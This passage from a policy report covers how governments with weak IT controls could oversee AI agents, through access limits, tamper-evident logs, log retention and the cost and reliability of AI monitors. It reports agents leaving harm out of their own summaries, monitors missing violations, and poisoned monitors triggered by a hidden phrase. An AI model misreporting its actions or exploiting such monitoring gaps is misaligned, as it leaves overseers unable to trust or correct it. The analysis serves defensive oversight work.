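| Administrator accounts with unnecessary rights | 31 | 23% |

These are counts of offices rather than accounts, so an office with one forgotten account counts the same as an office with hundreds. They still matter for AI agents because an office that is slow to close a departed clerk's account will probably be no faster to close an AI agent's account after its trial ends.

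The figure for test systems may understate the shortage of sandboxes, because a state body can keep its test and live systems separate and still have no synthetic records or spare computer for running an agent.

General ratings can hide these weaknesses. The same audit gave 100 of the 133 bodies a passing grade for their overall IT controls. Only 33 failed, so at least 59 of the 92 bodies that were slow to remove access passed. A development bank that checked only the overall grade before funding an agent would miss the slow removal of access.

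Four ministries also run systems for the rest of the government, so a fault in one can affect many offices. In MUSE, the finance ministry's accounting system, staff outside finance could carry out financial transactions, and one user could start, check and approve the same transfer. The ministry had not reviewed users' access during the year. MUSE has role-based permissions, but the ministry did not enforce them consistently. If the ministry replaced old software, it would therefore still need someone to manage the new permissions.

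### Findings from other countries

Kenya's government moved its ministries and counties to a new payroll system in December 2024. In the *Auditor-General's Audit Report on the Human Resource Information System-Kenya* (2025), auditors found no mechanism for testing changes before release and no team responsible for checking them. A four-month pilot had covered four national bodies but no county governments. In the counties they sampled, the auditors found 56 employees whose job grades had changed during the move without a promotion or new appointment. They concluded that a county pilot would have revealed such problems in time. Tests of an AI agent can also miss problems if the test environment does not resemble the offices where the agent will work.

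According to Capital FM (2026), Kenya's Cabinet said a special audit found that 720 people with editing rights had altered more than 4.7 million payroll records without an audit trail, and that some had edited their own records. Many of these changes were probably routine, because payrolls change every month. But an AI agent using any of those accounts could also have edited the payroll.

The Comptroller and Auditor General of India examined five of the ten modules of the state of Kerala's finance system, covering the years 2016 to 2023. *Information System Security Controls*, a chapter of the auditor's report, describes budget software running on a database that its maker had stopped supporting in April 2012. In November 2024 the state said it was still working on the replacement. The treasury had not had its own database administrator since August 2019 and relied on an outside agency, although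 seven officials had received six days of basic training. Building and maintaining a sandbox for such a system would be hard without an administrator. The auditor also noted, in a summary of the report, that missing records of earlier changes had left the state dependent on the company that integrated the system.

Shared accounts are hard to count because two people using one password look like one user. The Kerala system let the same username sign in from several computers at once, which made sharing easy but does not prove it happened. In Uganda, officials were believed to have shared finance-system passwords before four attempts to steal $24 million, according to TechCabal's *Shared passwords almost cost the Bank of Uganda 24 million dollars* (2016). Excessive access rights also remain a problem there. The Observer's *$21m BoU fraud report reveal shocking details* describes a 2024 fraud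 in which IT workers' accounts at the finance ministry had enough access to change who received a government payment.

South Africa's auditor-general rated security management at 191 public bodies for 2024–25 and found good controls at 69, concerning ones at 103 and poor ones at 19, according to the South African technology news site TechCentral. A separate technical assessment of 70 bodies found notable weaknesses at 45, often including weak access controls and unpatched systems. More bodies got worse than improved, even though the government spent 5.5 billion rand on IT infrastructure that year.

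Richer governments have the same faults, though perhaps less often. Among 26 of the largest agencies in the Australian state of New South Wales, five closed leavers' accounts late and four granted access without proper approval, according to IDM's *IT Governance Lacking in NSW Public Sector*. Five of 26 is 19%, compared with 69% in Tanzania. The gap is probably real but smaller than it looks, because the Tanzanian figure also includes staff who changed jobs and the Australian audit covered only large agencies, which tend to have more IT staff.

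In the US, the Illinois Auditor General checked the results of an annual access review and found that two accounts due for removal were still open, both at the same agency out of 31. Auditors can make such a precise finding only where somebody carries out the review, and 80 of the Tanzanian bodies had no regular review.

Even wealthy governments can be slow to fix the problems auditors find. The Australian National Audit Office's *Interim Report on Key Financial Controls of Major Entities* found that 78% of its 2024–25 findings had first been raised in earlier years. IT controls accounted for 65% of all findings, including failures to remove departing staff's access and to monitor privileged users. An audit can show a ministry what to fix before it deploys an agent, but the ministry may deploy the agent before fixing it.

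### An agent with a clerk's login

Suppose a finance ministry wants an agent to reconcile payments by comparing the ministry's records with the bank's and listing the differences. The agent needs to read both sets of records and write one list. The ministry gives it a clerk's login because that is the quickest way to connect it.

Auditors found that the same user in MUSE could start, check and approve several kinds of transaction. A login with these faults might also be able to cancel payments. In Kenya's finance system, auditors found many cancelled transactions with no evidence that anyone had approved them, according to The Star's *Auditor General report flags IFMIS inadequacies* (2025).

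| What the login permits | Needed to reconcile? | A mistake the agent could make |
|---|---|---|
| View payments and bank records | Yes | List a difference that does not exist |
| Cancel a payment | No | Cancel a valid payment that looks like a duplicate |
| Create a supplier | No | Add a second record for a supplier with a misspelt name |
| Record goods as received | No | Confirm a delivery that never came, so that an invoice matches |
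| Allocate, withdraw or transfer funds | No | Move money between accounts to remove a difference |
| Open or close a cash advance | No | Close an advance that an official has not repaid |

The agent needs only the first permission. It could misuse the others even without hidden aims, since an instruction to "resolve" differences might be enough. It could also approve its own mistakes, because the login does not require a second person's approval. Under the earlier formula, permission limits would block almost none of the harm this agent could do inside the finance system.

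Singapore's rule that officials can't give an agent more access than they have themselves offers little protection when the clerk already has too much.

A clerk may have used the same login for years without disaster. Clerks usually know which screens they shouldn't use, and they work slowly enough for colleagues to notice unusual activity. Kenya's 720 editors changed an average of about 6,500 records each. An agent making one change a second would change that many in under two hours.

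### The protection that paper gives

The strongest reason not to be alarmed is that agents still can't reach much of a poor state's work. In the Tanzanian audit, 32 bodies did core work such as billing or revenue collection by hand, and 80 kept their accounts outside MUSE without the required approval. About 300 Kenyan state corporations had not moved to the central payroll system, according to Radio Generation's *Cabinet approves sweeping payroll reforms after audit uncovers widespread system abuse*. MyJoyOnline reports that Ghana's auditor-general found public bodies did not put all their transactions through the national finance system.

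An AI agent in a capital city can't alter a paper land register in a district office. If a payment still needs a signed voucher, the agent can only propose it. Separate systems also limit the damage, since an error in one council's spreadsheet does not spread to the next council. A poor internet connection can stop a hosted model but not an open-weight model running on the office's own computer, though it could prevent a central agency from monitoring that model.

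Manual work protects records only if someone independent checks it. The Ghana Audit Service's *Technical and Forensic Audit Report of the Auditor-General* (2025) examined the National Service Authority, which places graduates in temporary posts and pays their allowances. The authority's software required seven levels of approval for the list of people to be paid, but staff bypassed these controls by uploading data manually and preparing the payroll outside the software. The same team enrolled people, prepared the payroll and initiated the payments. The auditors found 2.45 billion cedis in irregularities between 2018 and 2024, although the total may change if the authority produces missing evidence. The records listed some enrolled people with ages of up to 1,027 years, an error that a basic automatic check would have caught.

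A second signature is also a weaker check if the second signer has reason to fear the first. In The Fourth Estate's *System bypass* (2026), an internal auditor in Ghana said that the official under audit also appraises the auditor, provides the resources for the audit and approves the report. An AI agent's proposals might pass through an office like this with no one willing to question them.

Paper records stop protecting an office once a computer entry can move money or change someone's rights without a signed document. Linking systems extends an AI agent's reach further. Kenya's auditors rightly criticised the lack of a link between payroll and the finance system, because copying figures by hand causes errors and delays. Once the two are linked, however, a wrong payroll entry could become a payment without anyone retyping it. Without a paper original, the office also has nothing independent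 to compare with an altered record.

This change can be quick and uneven. In one year, Tanzanian local authorities' purchases outside the electronic procurement system fell from 31.8 billion shillings to 9.9 billion, while the health revenue that councils collected outside the approved system rose from 3.7 billion to 6.7 billion. A ministry may no longer have the protection it had last year, so it should repair access rights before it links systems or drops a paper step.

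### Cheap ways to limit an agent

The ministry in the example could avoid using the clerk's login. Each morning, staff could export the previous day's payments to a file with only the columns needed for reconciliation. The agent would have no connection to the finance system and would produce its list by comparing a copy of that file with the bank statement. If the agent damaged its copy, staff could make another from the live records.

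A read-only export works even when the software has no fine-grained permissions. However, the data are a day old, the files still contain private information that the office has to protect, and somebody has to make the export every day. If that becomes tedious, staff may be tempted to give the agent the login instead. Where the finance system has a view-only role, such as one meant for auditors, a separate account with that role would be easier to maintain.

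When the agent proposes a correction, a person can enter the final transaction. If the agent proposes 30 corrections a day and each takes three minutes to check and type, the work takes an hour and a half. The delay also gives staff time to question a sudden jump to 3,000 proposals before all of them are entered. This safeguard depends on the person reading each proposal, not just copying it.

To save time, an office may require a person to enter only transactions above a certain value. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India found that Kerala's treasury savings bank had no second-person check on transactions below 50,000 rupees. Such a gap may be tolerable for people who make occasional small mistakes, but an agent that repeated a 5,000-rupee error 1,000 times would misdirect 5 million rupees without reaching the threshold. A limit on the agent's daily total would catch this sooner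 than a limit on each transaction.

Exports can also replace part of a sandbox. The ministry could give the agent last year's payments, with names and account numbers replaced, and compare the differences it finds with those that clerks found at the time. The ministry could then measure how well the agent reconciles payments without setting up a second copy of the finance software. This test would not show what the agent might do with permission to change live records, so an agent that needs such permission would still need a proper sandbox.

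## State audits of logs and record keeping

An office that can't restrict an agent's account has to rely on records to find out what the agent did. Auditors in several countries have examined such records, mostly of human users' activity. Some found software that kept no log, and many more found logs that nobody read.

### Missing and unread logs

The National Audit Office of Tanzania reported that 82 of 133 public bodies (62%) did not consistently switch on or review logs of important database activity, and 99 (74%) did not regularly review their security logs. The first count combines bodies that had no log with bodies that had one but didn't review it, so it doesn't measure how often a log would capture an AI agent's action. The second count suggests that better logging alone would give most of these bodies more records that they don't regularly review.

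The ministries that run shared systems had similar problems. The finance ministry's software recorded unusual events automatically, but staff did not consistently examine them. At the ministry that runs the payroll, nobody monitored what administrators did with their accounts. Staff at the water ministry reported incidents by phone and WhatsApp instead of entering them in the official tool, so the auditors could not tell how long repairs took.

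The design document for Kenya's new payroll system called for detailed logs of users' activity. The Office of the Auditor-General found in 2025 that nobody had configured the system to produce them. A ministry that checked only the design would have believed that the logs existed. In January 2025, county payroll managers also could not generate the report for December, so they could not compare the two months for unusual changes.

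Georgia's finance ministry did not regularly monitor the logs of its public debt systems, according to *Performance Audit of Public Debt Management Information Systems*, a summary on the website of NIK, Poland's audit office. Richer governments also struggle to control the people who could alter a log. In a question recorded in the Singapore Ministry of Finance's *Continued Scrutiny by AGO on AGD's IT Security Controls*, a member of parliament said that auditors had flagged weak controls over the most privileged operating-system account for three years. Anyone with that kind of account can often delete logs, although the member did not allege that anyone had.

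Suppliers can also end up controlling a government's records. In Tanzania, 44 public bodies used IT suppliers without a formal contract, so they have no clear right to their logs if the supplier leaves. Eastleigh Voice's *Audit flags Sh44.8bn mystery on eCitizen, exposes weak controls and vendor grip* covers an audit of the portal that Kenyans use for government services. The portal's figures differed so much from the government's revenue statements that the auditors could not verify who had received 44.8 billion shillings. These audits show that governments depend on suppliers, but none describes a log that disappeared with one.

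### Malawi's Cashgate fraud

In 2013, a group used Malawi's government finance system to pay companies that had supplied nothing, then deleted the records of those payments. Malawi's press called the scandal Cashgate. A forensic audit by the British accounting firm Baker Tilly, *Report on Fraud and Mismanagement of Malawi Government Finances* (2014), reconstructed what happened between April and September 2013.

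Some of the companies opened new bank accounts two or three months before the money arrived, and others used dormant accounts. Someone entered payments to them in the finance system, and the Accountant General's Department printed the cheques. Senior officials signed without checking what the payments were for. One said that two other people had already reviewed each payment. The central bank told the auditors that it honoured every cheque printed in the system, whether or not the account had enough money. The companies then withdrew most of the money in cash, usually within three weeks.

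Someone then used four people's accounts to delete 598 lines of data, which made up 151 transactions. An IT administrator had reportedly given those four people full administrator rights. Staff shared passwords, so the auditors could not confirm who made the deletions. Some of the deleted lines were probably genuine small payments that happened to be next to fraudulent ones.

The auditors could tell that 259 of the 598 deleted lines were deleted between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., so the system evidently kept some trace of the deletions. But nobody ran or read reports of unusual activity. A simple alert for night-time deletions would have flagged those 259 lines, and an alert for any deletion would have flagged all 598.

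A bank reconciliation, an even simpler check, would have worked without a log. Accountants compare their own records with the bank's, and a payment deleted from one still appears in the other. The Accountant General's Department had not completed a reconciliation since April 2012 because its accountants believed they could do one only inside the finance system. The Auditor General had not raised the omission either.

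Baker Tilly credits the discovery to staff who noticed irregularities in a routine budget report, while the Basel Institute on Governance attributes it to a violent incident. Both may have contributed.

To rebuild the audit trail, the auditors used records from outside the finance system. They looked for patterns in 368,526 transactions from the government's main accounts at the central bank, then picked out 501 that were very large or had the same value as another payment. For these and the deleted payments, they collected any available cheque images, and they followed suspicious payments into commercial banks. The central bank first extracted the data without supervision, and this version differed slightly from one its staff extracted while the auditors watched. Seven commercial banks at first refused to release their records, citing client confidentiality, so the auditors had to use subpoenas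 and a court order.

The auditors did not contact banks abroad, which were outside Malawi's jurisdiction. A ministry could face the same obstacle if a foreign AI company held the only full record of what its agent did, so the ministry's contract should guarantee access to that record.

Malawi's Auditor General said the country could not afford to hire local auditors to examine the system, according to Nyasa Times' *Malawi justifies hiring of UK auditors Baker Tilly on Cashgate*. The British government paid for Baker Tilly's work.

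Estimates of the loss vary because they include different things. Baker Tilly's second report, National Audit Office Malawi's *Report on Fraud and Mismanagement of Malawi Government Finances* (2014), gives these totals:

| Type of payment | Billion kwacha |
|---|---|
| 104 cheques cashed, entries deleted | 6.9 |
| 32 similar cheques, entries not deleted | 1.3 |
| Overpriced purchases and other ineligible spending | 7.3 |
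| Doubtful payments that needed more evidence | 8.8 |
| Total | 24.3 |

The deleted payments were worth about $20 million at the exchange rate of August 2013. Mail & Guardian's *Malawi ‘theft’ balloons to R540m* (2015) reported the larger figure of 24 billion kwacha, which includes police and army purchases that had not been deleted. A later audit reduced another, much larger suspected loss from 577 billion kwacha to 236 billion. Nyasa Times' *Interrogating forensic audit report of MK577bn cashgate* warns that the figure could rise again, because the cashbooks of the police, the army and the presidential residences had not been independently examined.

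The 32 cheques whose entries survived show the risk of relying too much on the log. Nobody had tampered with those records, so a reviewer could have discovered the fraud only by asking whether the goods had arrived.

### How a tamper-evident log works

Malawi's finance system numbered its entries in order, and when auditors restored old backups, they found 109 numbers missing from one ministry's sequence. The gaps may not have come from deletions. The auditors also could not establish who had held the backup files, which made the files weak evidence. Someone who controls a database can also hide a gap by renumbering the remaining entries.

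A tamper-evident log makes undetected tampering harder by giving each entry a hash, a short code calculated from the entry and the previous hash. For example, in a log of five payments, each hash could be calculated by multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the payment, and keeping only the last three digits.

| Entry | Payment | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 0 × 7 + 250 = 250 | 250 |
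| 2 | 400 | 250 × 7 + 400 = 2,150 | 150 |
| 3 | 900 | 150 × 7 + 900 = 1,950 | 950 |
| 4 | 120 | 950 × 7 + 120 = 6,770 | 770 |
| 5 | 300 | 770 × 7 + 300 = 5,690 | 690 |

If someone deletes entry 3, entry 4 follows entry 2. Entry 4's code should then be 170, the last three digits of 150 × 7 + 120 = 1,170, but the log still has 770. Anyone who repeats the calculation will see that the chain is broken.

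An administrator could repair the chain by recalculating the later codes. Entry 4 would become 170 and entry 5 would become 490, and the shortened log would look consistent. The deletion is detectable only if someone outside the office already has the original final code, 690.

The three-digit code is too simple for real use because, after the deletion, a forger could restore the code to 690 by changing the last payment from 300 to 500. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, whose codes are 64 characters long, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different log produce the same code.

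The outside copy of the code protects only the entries made before it was sent. If an office sends its latest code to the auditor every midnight, an administrator can still delete the current day's entries and rebuild the chain before midnight. Sending the code every hour would leave the administrator at most an hour to do this.

The chain also protects only actions that the log captured. Kenya's payroll system did not record what users did, so a chain would have had nothing to protect. A false entry gets a valid code too, so a voucher for goods that never arrived would pass every check. Somebody also has to compare the codes. Malawi already had an independent record of every payment at its central bank, but its accountants did not compare that record with their own for more than a year.

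### Where to keep the evidence

A ministry can protect its log in several ways, which differ in cost and in the skill they require.

| Method | Cost | Skill needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage, which blocks changes for a set period | Discs, or a cloud subscription | Someone to set the period and keep the master account away from the agent's administrator | Entries can change before they reach it |
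| Full copy at the audit institution | A second store and a network link | Staff at both ends, and rules on personal data | Depends on the audit institution's own capacity |
| External anchoring, which places only the latest hash outside the office | Almost nothing | A programmer to build the chain, and someone to check it | Reveals a change but cannot restore the lost entries |

Anchoring takes few resources because the hash is only 64 characters long. A clerk could text it to the auditor, or the government could print it in its official gazette. The hash also contains no readable personal information. But if it reveals a deletion, the office still needs a full copy of the log to find out what is missing.

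A low-capacity operator should probably start with a full copy of the log. Write-once discs would do if the audit institution collects them rather than leaving them with the technician who runs the agent. This needs no programmer and would work with old finance software that nobody can safely modify. The audit institution would need a routine for comparing its copy with the live log and a record of who has handled the discs.

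### What an agent's log must hold

An ordinary log might show that an account cancelled payment 4471 at 10:32. If the account belongs to an AI agent, a reviewer needs more information to judge whether the cancellation was wrong and whether it could happen again.

| What the log should add | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Instructions from the operator and the user | Whether anyone asked for the cancellation |
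| Documents and data the agent read | Whether a misleading or hostile document prompted it |
| Each tool call, with its input and result | What the agent tried to change, and whether it succeeded |
| Model version and settings | Which other cases the same version handled |
| Delegated authority | Who allowed the agent to act, within what limits and until when |
| Any human approval | Who approved the action, and what they saw |

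The model version is easy to overlook when keeping logs because the company that runs a hosted model may update it without the ministry installing anything. If an update makes the agent misread a form, an office that has recorded the version can find the affected cases. Without that record, staff would have to guess from the dates.

The software that passes the agent's requests to the database should write this log rather than the agent itself, because agents often leave harm out of their own summaries, as the ROGUE-AI tests showed. The software should write an entry before it carries out each request and add the result afterwards. If it can't write the entry, it should refuse the request. The fuller record also helps distinguish the agent's mistakes from a colleague's.

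These additions make the log much larger. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a month and an ordinary entry takes up 500 bytes, for a total of 5 megabytes. If each entry also includes all the text the model received, perhaps 80 kilobytes, the log grows to 800 megabytes a month, 160 times as much. A year's log, about 10 gigabytes, would still fit on a cheap memory stick, and a month's log would take less than two hours to send to the auditor over a slow connection of one megabit per second. Storage becomes a significant expense only with many agents, or with agents that save images of the screen at every step.

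The larger risk is overwriting, because many systems give a log a fixed amount of space and replace the oldest entries when it is full. With one gigabyte of space, the ordinary log would last more than 16 years, but the agent's log would start to lose entries after about five weeks. OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover that its agent had entered the Australian health portal, and by then a log of this size would have overwritten the evidence.

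### How long to keep the log

Three of the four Tanzanian ministries that run shared systems had no formally approved policy on how long to keep their logs. Without one, logs may be kept for the software's default period or until a technician needs the disk space.

The timing of audits gives a rough minimum for how long logs should be kept. Tanzania's auditor reported in March 2026 on a financial year that began in July 2024, so the earliest actions in that year were already 20 months old. A ministry that kept its logs for only 12 months would have deleted the records of those actions before the report came out. Investigations can reach back further. The company that installed Malawi's finance system searched three months of records for deletions, but auditors later found unexplained gaps from earlier periods.

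Privacy law often conflicts with keeping logs for audits, because it generally requires an office to delete personal information it no longer needs. An agent's log may contain medical letters or bank details that the agent read while handling a case. An office can meet both requirements by keeping a short entry for each action for several years and deleting the full text sooner.

Deleting text from an ordinary hash chain would break the chain, but the office can store the text separately and put only a hash of it in the chain. It can then delete the text and leave the chain intact. If the text is easy to guess, such as an identity number, someone could test possible numbers until one matched the hash. The office should therefore add a long random value to the text before hashing it, and delete that value along with the text.

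The law or a written policy also needs to name someone who can suspend log deletion during an investigation. This should not be the official who runs the agent, because that official may prefer a short record.

### Estonia's identities for agents

Estonia is trying to let computers check what an AI agent is authorized to do. In June 2026 its government agreed to create "AI ID codes", according to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). A person or company could restrict an agent to viewing data, preparing a document, drawing up a payment, or acting within a financial limit, so the agent would not need all of its user's permissions.

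*Reason Reserve / Aruait*, a related project of the Estonian Information System Authority, describes how public bodies that receive agents' requests should be able to check whom an agent represents and what it may do, and later establish what it did and under which authority. Permission to read information would not imply permission to change it, and users could withdraw permissions. The project has a budget of 1 million euros, runs from May 2026 to April 2028, and will test one complete service.

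A poorer state could not get the same result as Estonia for 1 million euros. Estonia shared fifth place in a 2026 OECD ranking of digital governments, according to Euronews' *Estonia creates AI ID codes to govern autonomous agents* (2026). It already has electronic identities, a secure system for exchanging data between public bodies, and a service that records who may act for whom. A state without these systems would have to build them first.

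Estonia's plan is also unfinished. The Information System Authority has not settled the technical design, and the technology news site DigiconAsia lists enforcement, liability and timelines among the unresolved issues.

For an agent that works only inside one ministry, a paper register could help auditors trace its actions to the official who authorised it. Each agent would have its own account and a page in the register stating which official authorised it, what it may do and when the permission ends. Every log entry would cite the page number. The register would not help with an outside agent that claims to act for a citizen, because the ministry would have no way to check the claim. Until it has one, it could ask citizens to confirm such requests themselves.

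## Prices and supply of monitoring models and computing

Most of the Tanzanian public bodies in the national audit did not regularly review their security logs. A monitor model could read every entry in an agent's log each day. At late-2026 prices, many ministries could afford the model itself, although a common objection is that poor states could not. Ministries would find it harder to check whether the model works, especially in their own languages.

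### What a monitor costs to run

Companies that host models charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose a large ministry's agents complete 10,000 tasks a day, and each task leaves a record of 50,000 tokens, including the documents the agent read. The monitor would have to read 500 million tokens a day. If it wrote a 200-token verdict on each task, it would also produce 2 million tokens a day.

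As of October 2026, CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing* listed GPT-6 Luna, a small hosted model, at 10 cents per million tokens read and 50 cents per million written. At those prices, the monitor would cost $51 a day, or about $18,600 a year. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b costs 3.9 cents and 18 cents for the same amounts when a cloud company runs it, according to LM Market Cap's *OpenAI API pricing*. Larger models cost far more. The mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra costs $2 and $12, even after a 20% cut in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026).

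Auditors' pay varies widely, so the table compares these bills with two illustrative salaries.

| Monitor | Yearly bill | Auditors at $6,000 a year | Auditors at $90,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | $7,200 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $18,600 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $374,000 | 62 | 4.2 |

The GPT-6 Luna bill is a significant expense for a ministry that pays its auditors $6,000, but three auditors could not review the same number of records. A 50,000-token record is about 37,500 words, which takes two and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute. Three people reading all day would finish about nine of the 10,000 records, although they would rarely need to read a whole one.

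The cost of a monitor is better compared with the cost of the agent it checks than with a salary. At standard prices, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Terra would cost at least $365,000 a year for this work, because it has to read or write every token in the record at least once. A GPT-6 Luna monitor would add at most about 5% to that, so a ministry that can pay for the agent can usually pay for a cheap monitor. Most low-capacity operators would have far less work to check. At 10,000 tasks a month, rather than 10,000 a day, the GPT-6 Luna monitor would cost about $50 a month.

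These bills are for a monitor that reads each record once, after the task is over. A monitor that can block harmful actions must check every action before it happens. If a task has 20 actions and the monitor rereads the growing record each time, it reads about ten times as much text, and the yearly reading cost rises from $18,250 to about $192,000. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal price for text it has recently processed and stored, which could reduce the cost to about $36,000, plus any storage fee. A poor office could save more by checking only hard-to-reverse actions in advance and the rest overnight, at half the standard rate.

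Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, are more pessimistic about costs. They argue that a bank that logged everything its agents did could not practically keep and process the data. They also cite Anthropic's finding that real-time checks of a model's outputs can raise running costs by more than 20%. Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle for a ministry, since even a year of these records would fit on one ordinary disk. A more serious problem, which they also raise, is that the records are spread among several companies that do not share them. A ministry would need an engineer to combine them before any monitor could read them.

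The bills also leave out the cost of pre-deployment tests and of people to handle the flags.

### Whether falling prices will solve the problem

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. They estimate that this cost has fallen 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of a monitor as good as GPT-6 Luna would fall from $18,600 to about $1,400 in one year.

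Prices will probably fall more slowly for a model of this kind. Roodman and Bye found that prices drop fastest just after a model first reaches a level of performance, and that two years later they are falling 4.7-fold a year. Small models mostly offer abilities that larger ones had earlier, so the slower rate may be a better guide. At that rate, the bill would fall to about $4,000. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also gives a lower overall estimate, of 5- to 10-fold a year. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, suggested that AI companies may be using investors' money to sell at a loss. If so, some prices could rise again.

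A fixed benchmark score is also the wrong target for a monitor if the agents it checks keep improving. OpenAI found that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol, its most powerful model of that generation, caught significantly more misbehaviour than monitors built on Terra or Luna. Part of the gap arose because OpenAI had tuned the monitor's instructions for Sol. Still, a ministry that upgrades its agent but keeps the old monitor may miss more misbehaviour, even as the monitor gets cheaper to run each year.

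Operators can limit the cost by using a cheap monitor first and a better one only where needed. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with four layers, from lightweight probes of a model's internal activity to an automated investigation. Each layer costs more than the last and examines fewer cases. A ministry might have GPT-6 Luna read every task and GPT-5.6 Terra reread the 2% that Luna flags. This would cost about $26,000 a year, compared with $374,000 if Terra read every task.

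The weakness of this design is that Terra never checks the traffic that Luna fails to flag. To address this problem, OpenAI sends its second layer a random 5% of the traffic that its first layer does not flag. If the ministry did the same, its bill would rise to about $44,000, and it could roughly measure how much Luna was missing.

### Running a monitor inside the country

Some ministries may not be allowed, or may not want, to send their records abroad. They would need suitable computers in their own country, and few countries have large data centres for AI. Researchers at Oxford counted 33 countries with public cloud computing for AI in 2025, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Twenty-four of these could train models, while the other nine had only the hardware to run them. South Africa was the only African country on the list, and Brazil the only South American one.

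In *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu ask who owns data centres and whose chips they contain, as well as where they are. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* reports that American companies operate 87 AI hubs worldwide. A ministry that keeps its records in the country could therefore still depend on a foreign company.

The count is weaker evidence of whether a ministry could run one monitor. Its method, also described in the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, concentrates on public cloud providers and can miss government and private machines. Running a monitor also takes far less computing than training a model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the leading models. An office with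 one good computer might still be able to monitor a small agent, even in a country with no AI data centre.

Whether one computer is enough depends on the workload. Reading 10,000 records a month requires processing about 190 tokens a second continuously, while reading 10,000 a day requires about 5,800. The larger load might need several chips and someone to divide the work among them. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the specialised chips in data centres cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand exceeds supply. At an illustrative $30,000, one chip would cost as much as running gpt-oss-120b on a cloud company's computers for four years. A ministry is therefore unlikely to save money by running its own monitor, though it might accept the cost to keep its records at home.

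The reliability of electricity matters more than its price. A machine that draws one kilowatt all year uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $1,750 at 20 cents each. But if the monitor has power for only 18 hours a day, while the agent and the database run in a data centre with its own generators, the agent could work unmonitored for a quarter of the time. An office can avoid this by making the agent's software stop whenever the monitor does not respond, but every power cut would then interrupt the service.

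Engineers may be the hardest part to supply. Somebody has to install the monitor, update it and notice if it has stopped reading new records. Kerala's treasury went years without its own database administrator, even though the state has a large software industry. Countries with little computing power also find it harder to keep skilled people, according to the NZ Herald.

New data centres would help only some of these offices. TechRepublic's *Global Divide* describes a $500 million plan to build five in Africa, which would meet only a fraction of demand. Monitoring is a small part of that demand, so a few shared machines run by a regional body might serve many ministries. The ministries would still have to agree on who may see whose records.

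### How a ministry could know that a monitor works

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. A good monitor should detect ordinary mistakes as well as unauthorised actions. To rely on a monitor, a ministry needs evidence that it catches harm in the ministry's own kind of work, reads everything it is supposed to, and does not fail on the same cases as the agent.

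Even a leading model can fail as a monitor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the agent's actions and 51% when it also saw the agent's full written reasoning. The published results do not explain the difference or give the number of records. In other tests, reading the reasoning helped monitors catch problems they would otherwise have missed. A ministry therefore can't assume that giving its monitor more to read will help it catch more violations.

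The institute warned that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. A ministry is especially likely to have this problem because it is easiest to buy the agent and the monitor under one contract. Buying the monitor from a different company costs little extra at these prices, but Yang's experiments suggest that different models still miss many of the same things. Changing supplier also does not remove every limit on monitoring. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several of the properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening.

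Buyers have few independent results to consult. *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) summarises a report by the US standards institute NIST, which found no validated methods or agreed measures for monitoring AI systems in use. The report also found that model providers and the organisations that use their models often hold different information. OpenAI did not publish the detection rates behind its comparison of monitors.

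Outside testers can find faults that a customer would never see. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors the agents its own staff use. They found that the monitor may have failed to read about 10% of the coding-agent traffic it was supposed to read between May and July. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses they reported. The test was a pilot, OpenAI could remove confidential information from the results, and the testers examined an older version of the system. Still, the gap existed even though OpenAI has its own monitoring team, and a ministry would find it much harder to discover one in a product it had bought.

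Even a careful buyer would be unable to detect some faults in a monitoring model. AISI and its partners found that data poisoning, in which someone adds harmful examples to a model's training data, may be easier than researchers had believed. A poisoned monitor could behave normally until a particular phrase appeared. A ministry can test for ordinary misses by planting errors in its records, but it has no practical way to search for an unknown phrase, so it has to rely on the supplier's assurance that the model has not been poisoned.

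The only thing the ministry has to supply itself is a set of written rules for what the agent may do. Chetan Arora, a specialist in software systems quoted in The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*, argues that a monitor is only as good as the boundary it checks against. Arora warns that monitors are likely to miss an agent that uses an authorised tool for an unintended purpose. If no official has written down when the pension agent may suspend a payment, even an excellent monitor has no rule for judging a suspension.

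### Monitoring in local languages

Developers train language models on far more text in English than in languages such as Amharic or Quechua, so a monitor that works well in English may work badly on a ministry's files in those languages. A weaker monitor tends to miss more harm and to raise more false alarms.

In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, the office's 40 reviews covered about 1.7 of the 10 real harms on average. If the monitor catches 60% of harmful actions in the local language instead of 90%, and wrongly flags 6% of harmless ones instead of 2%, it flags 6 harmful actions and about 600 harmless ones. The same 40 reviews then cover only about 0.4 real harms on average, a drop of about three-quarters, even though the share of harmful actions the monitor catches fell by only a third.

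An agent and a monitor with similar training may make the same language errors. If the agent misreads a word on a disability form, the monitor may misread it too and approve the result. Monitoring may also cost more in less common languages, because models often split their words into more tokens. At a fixed price per token, a text that needs three times as many tokens costs three times as much to check.

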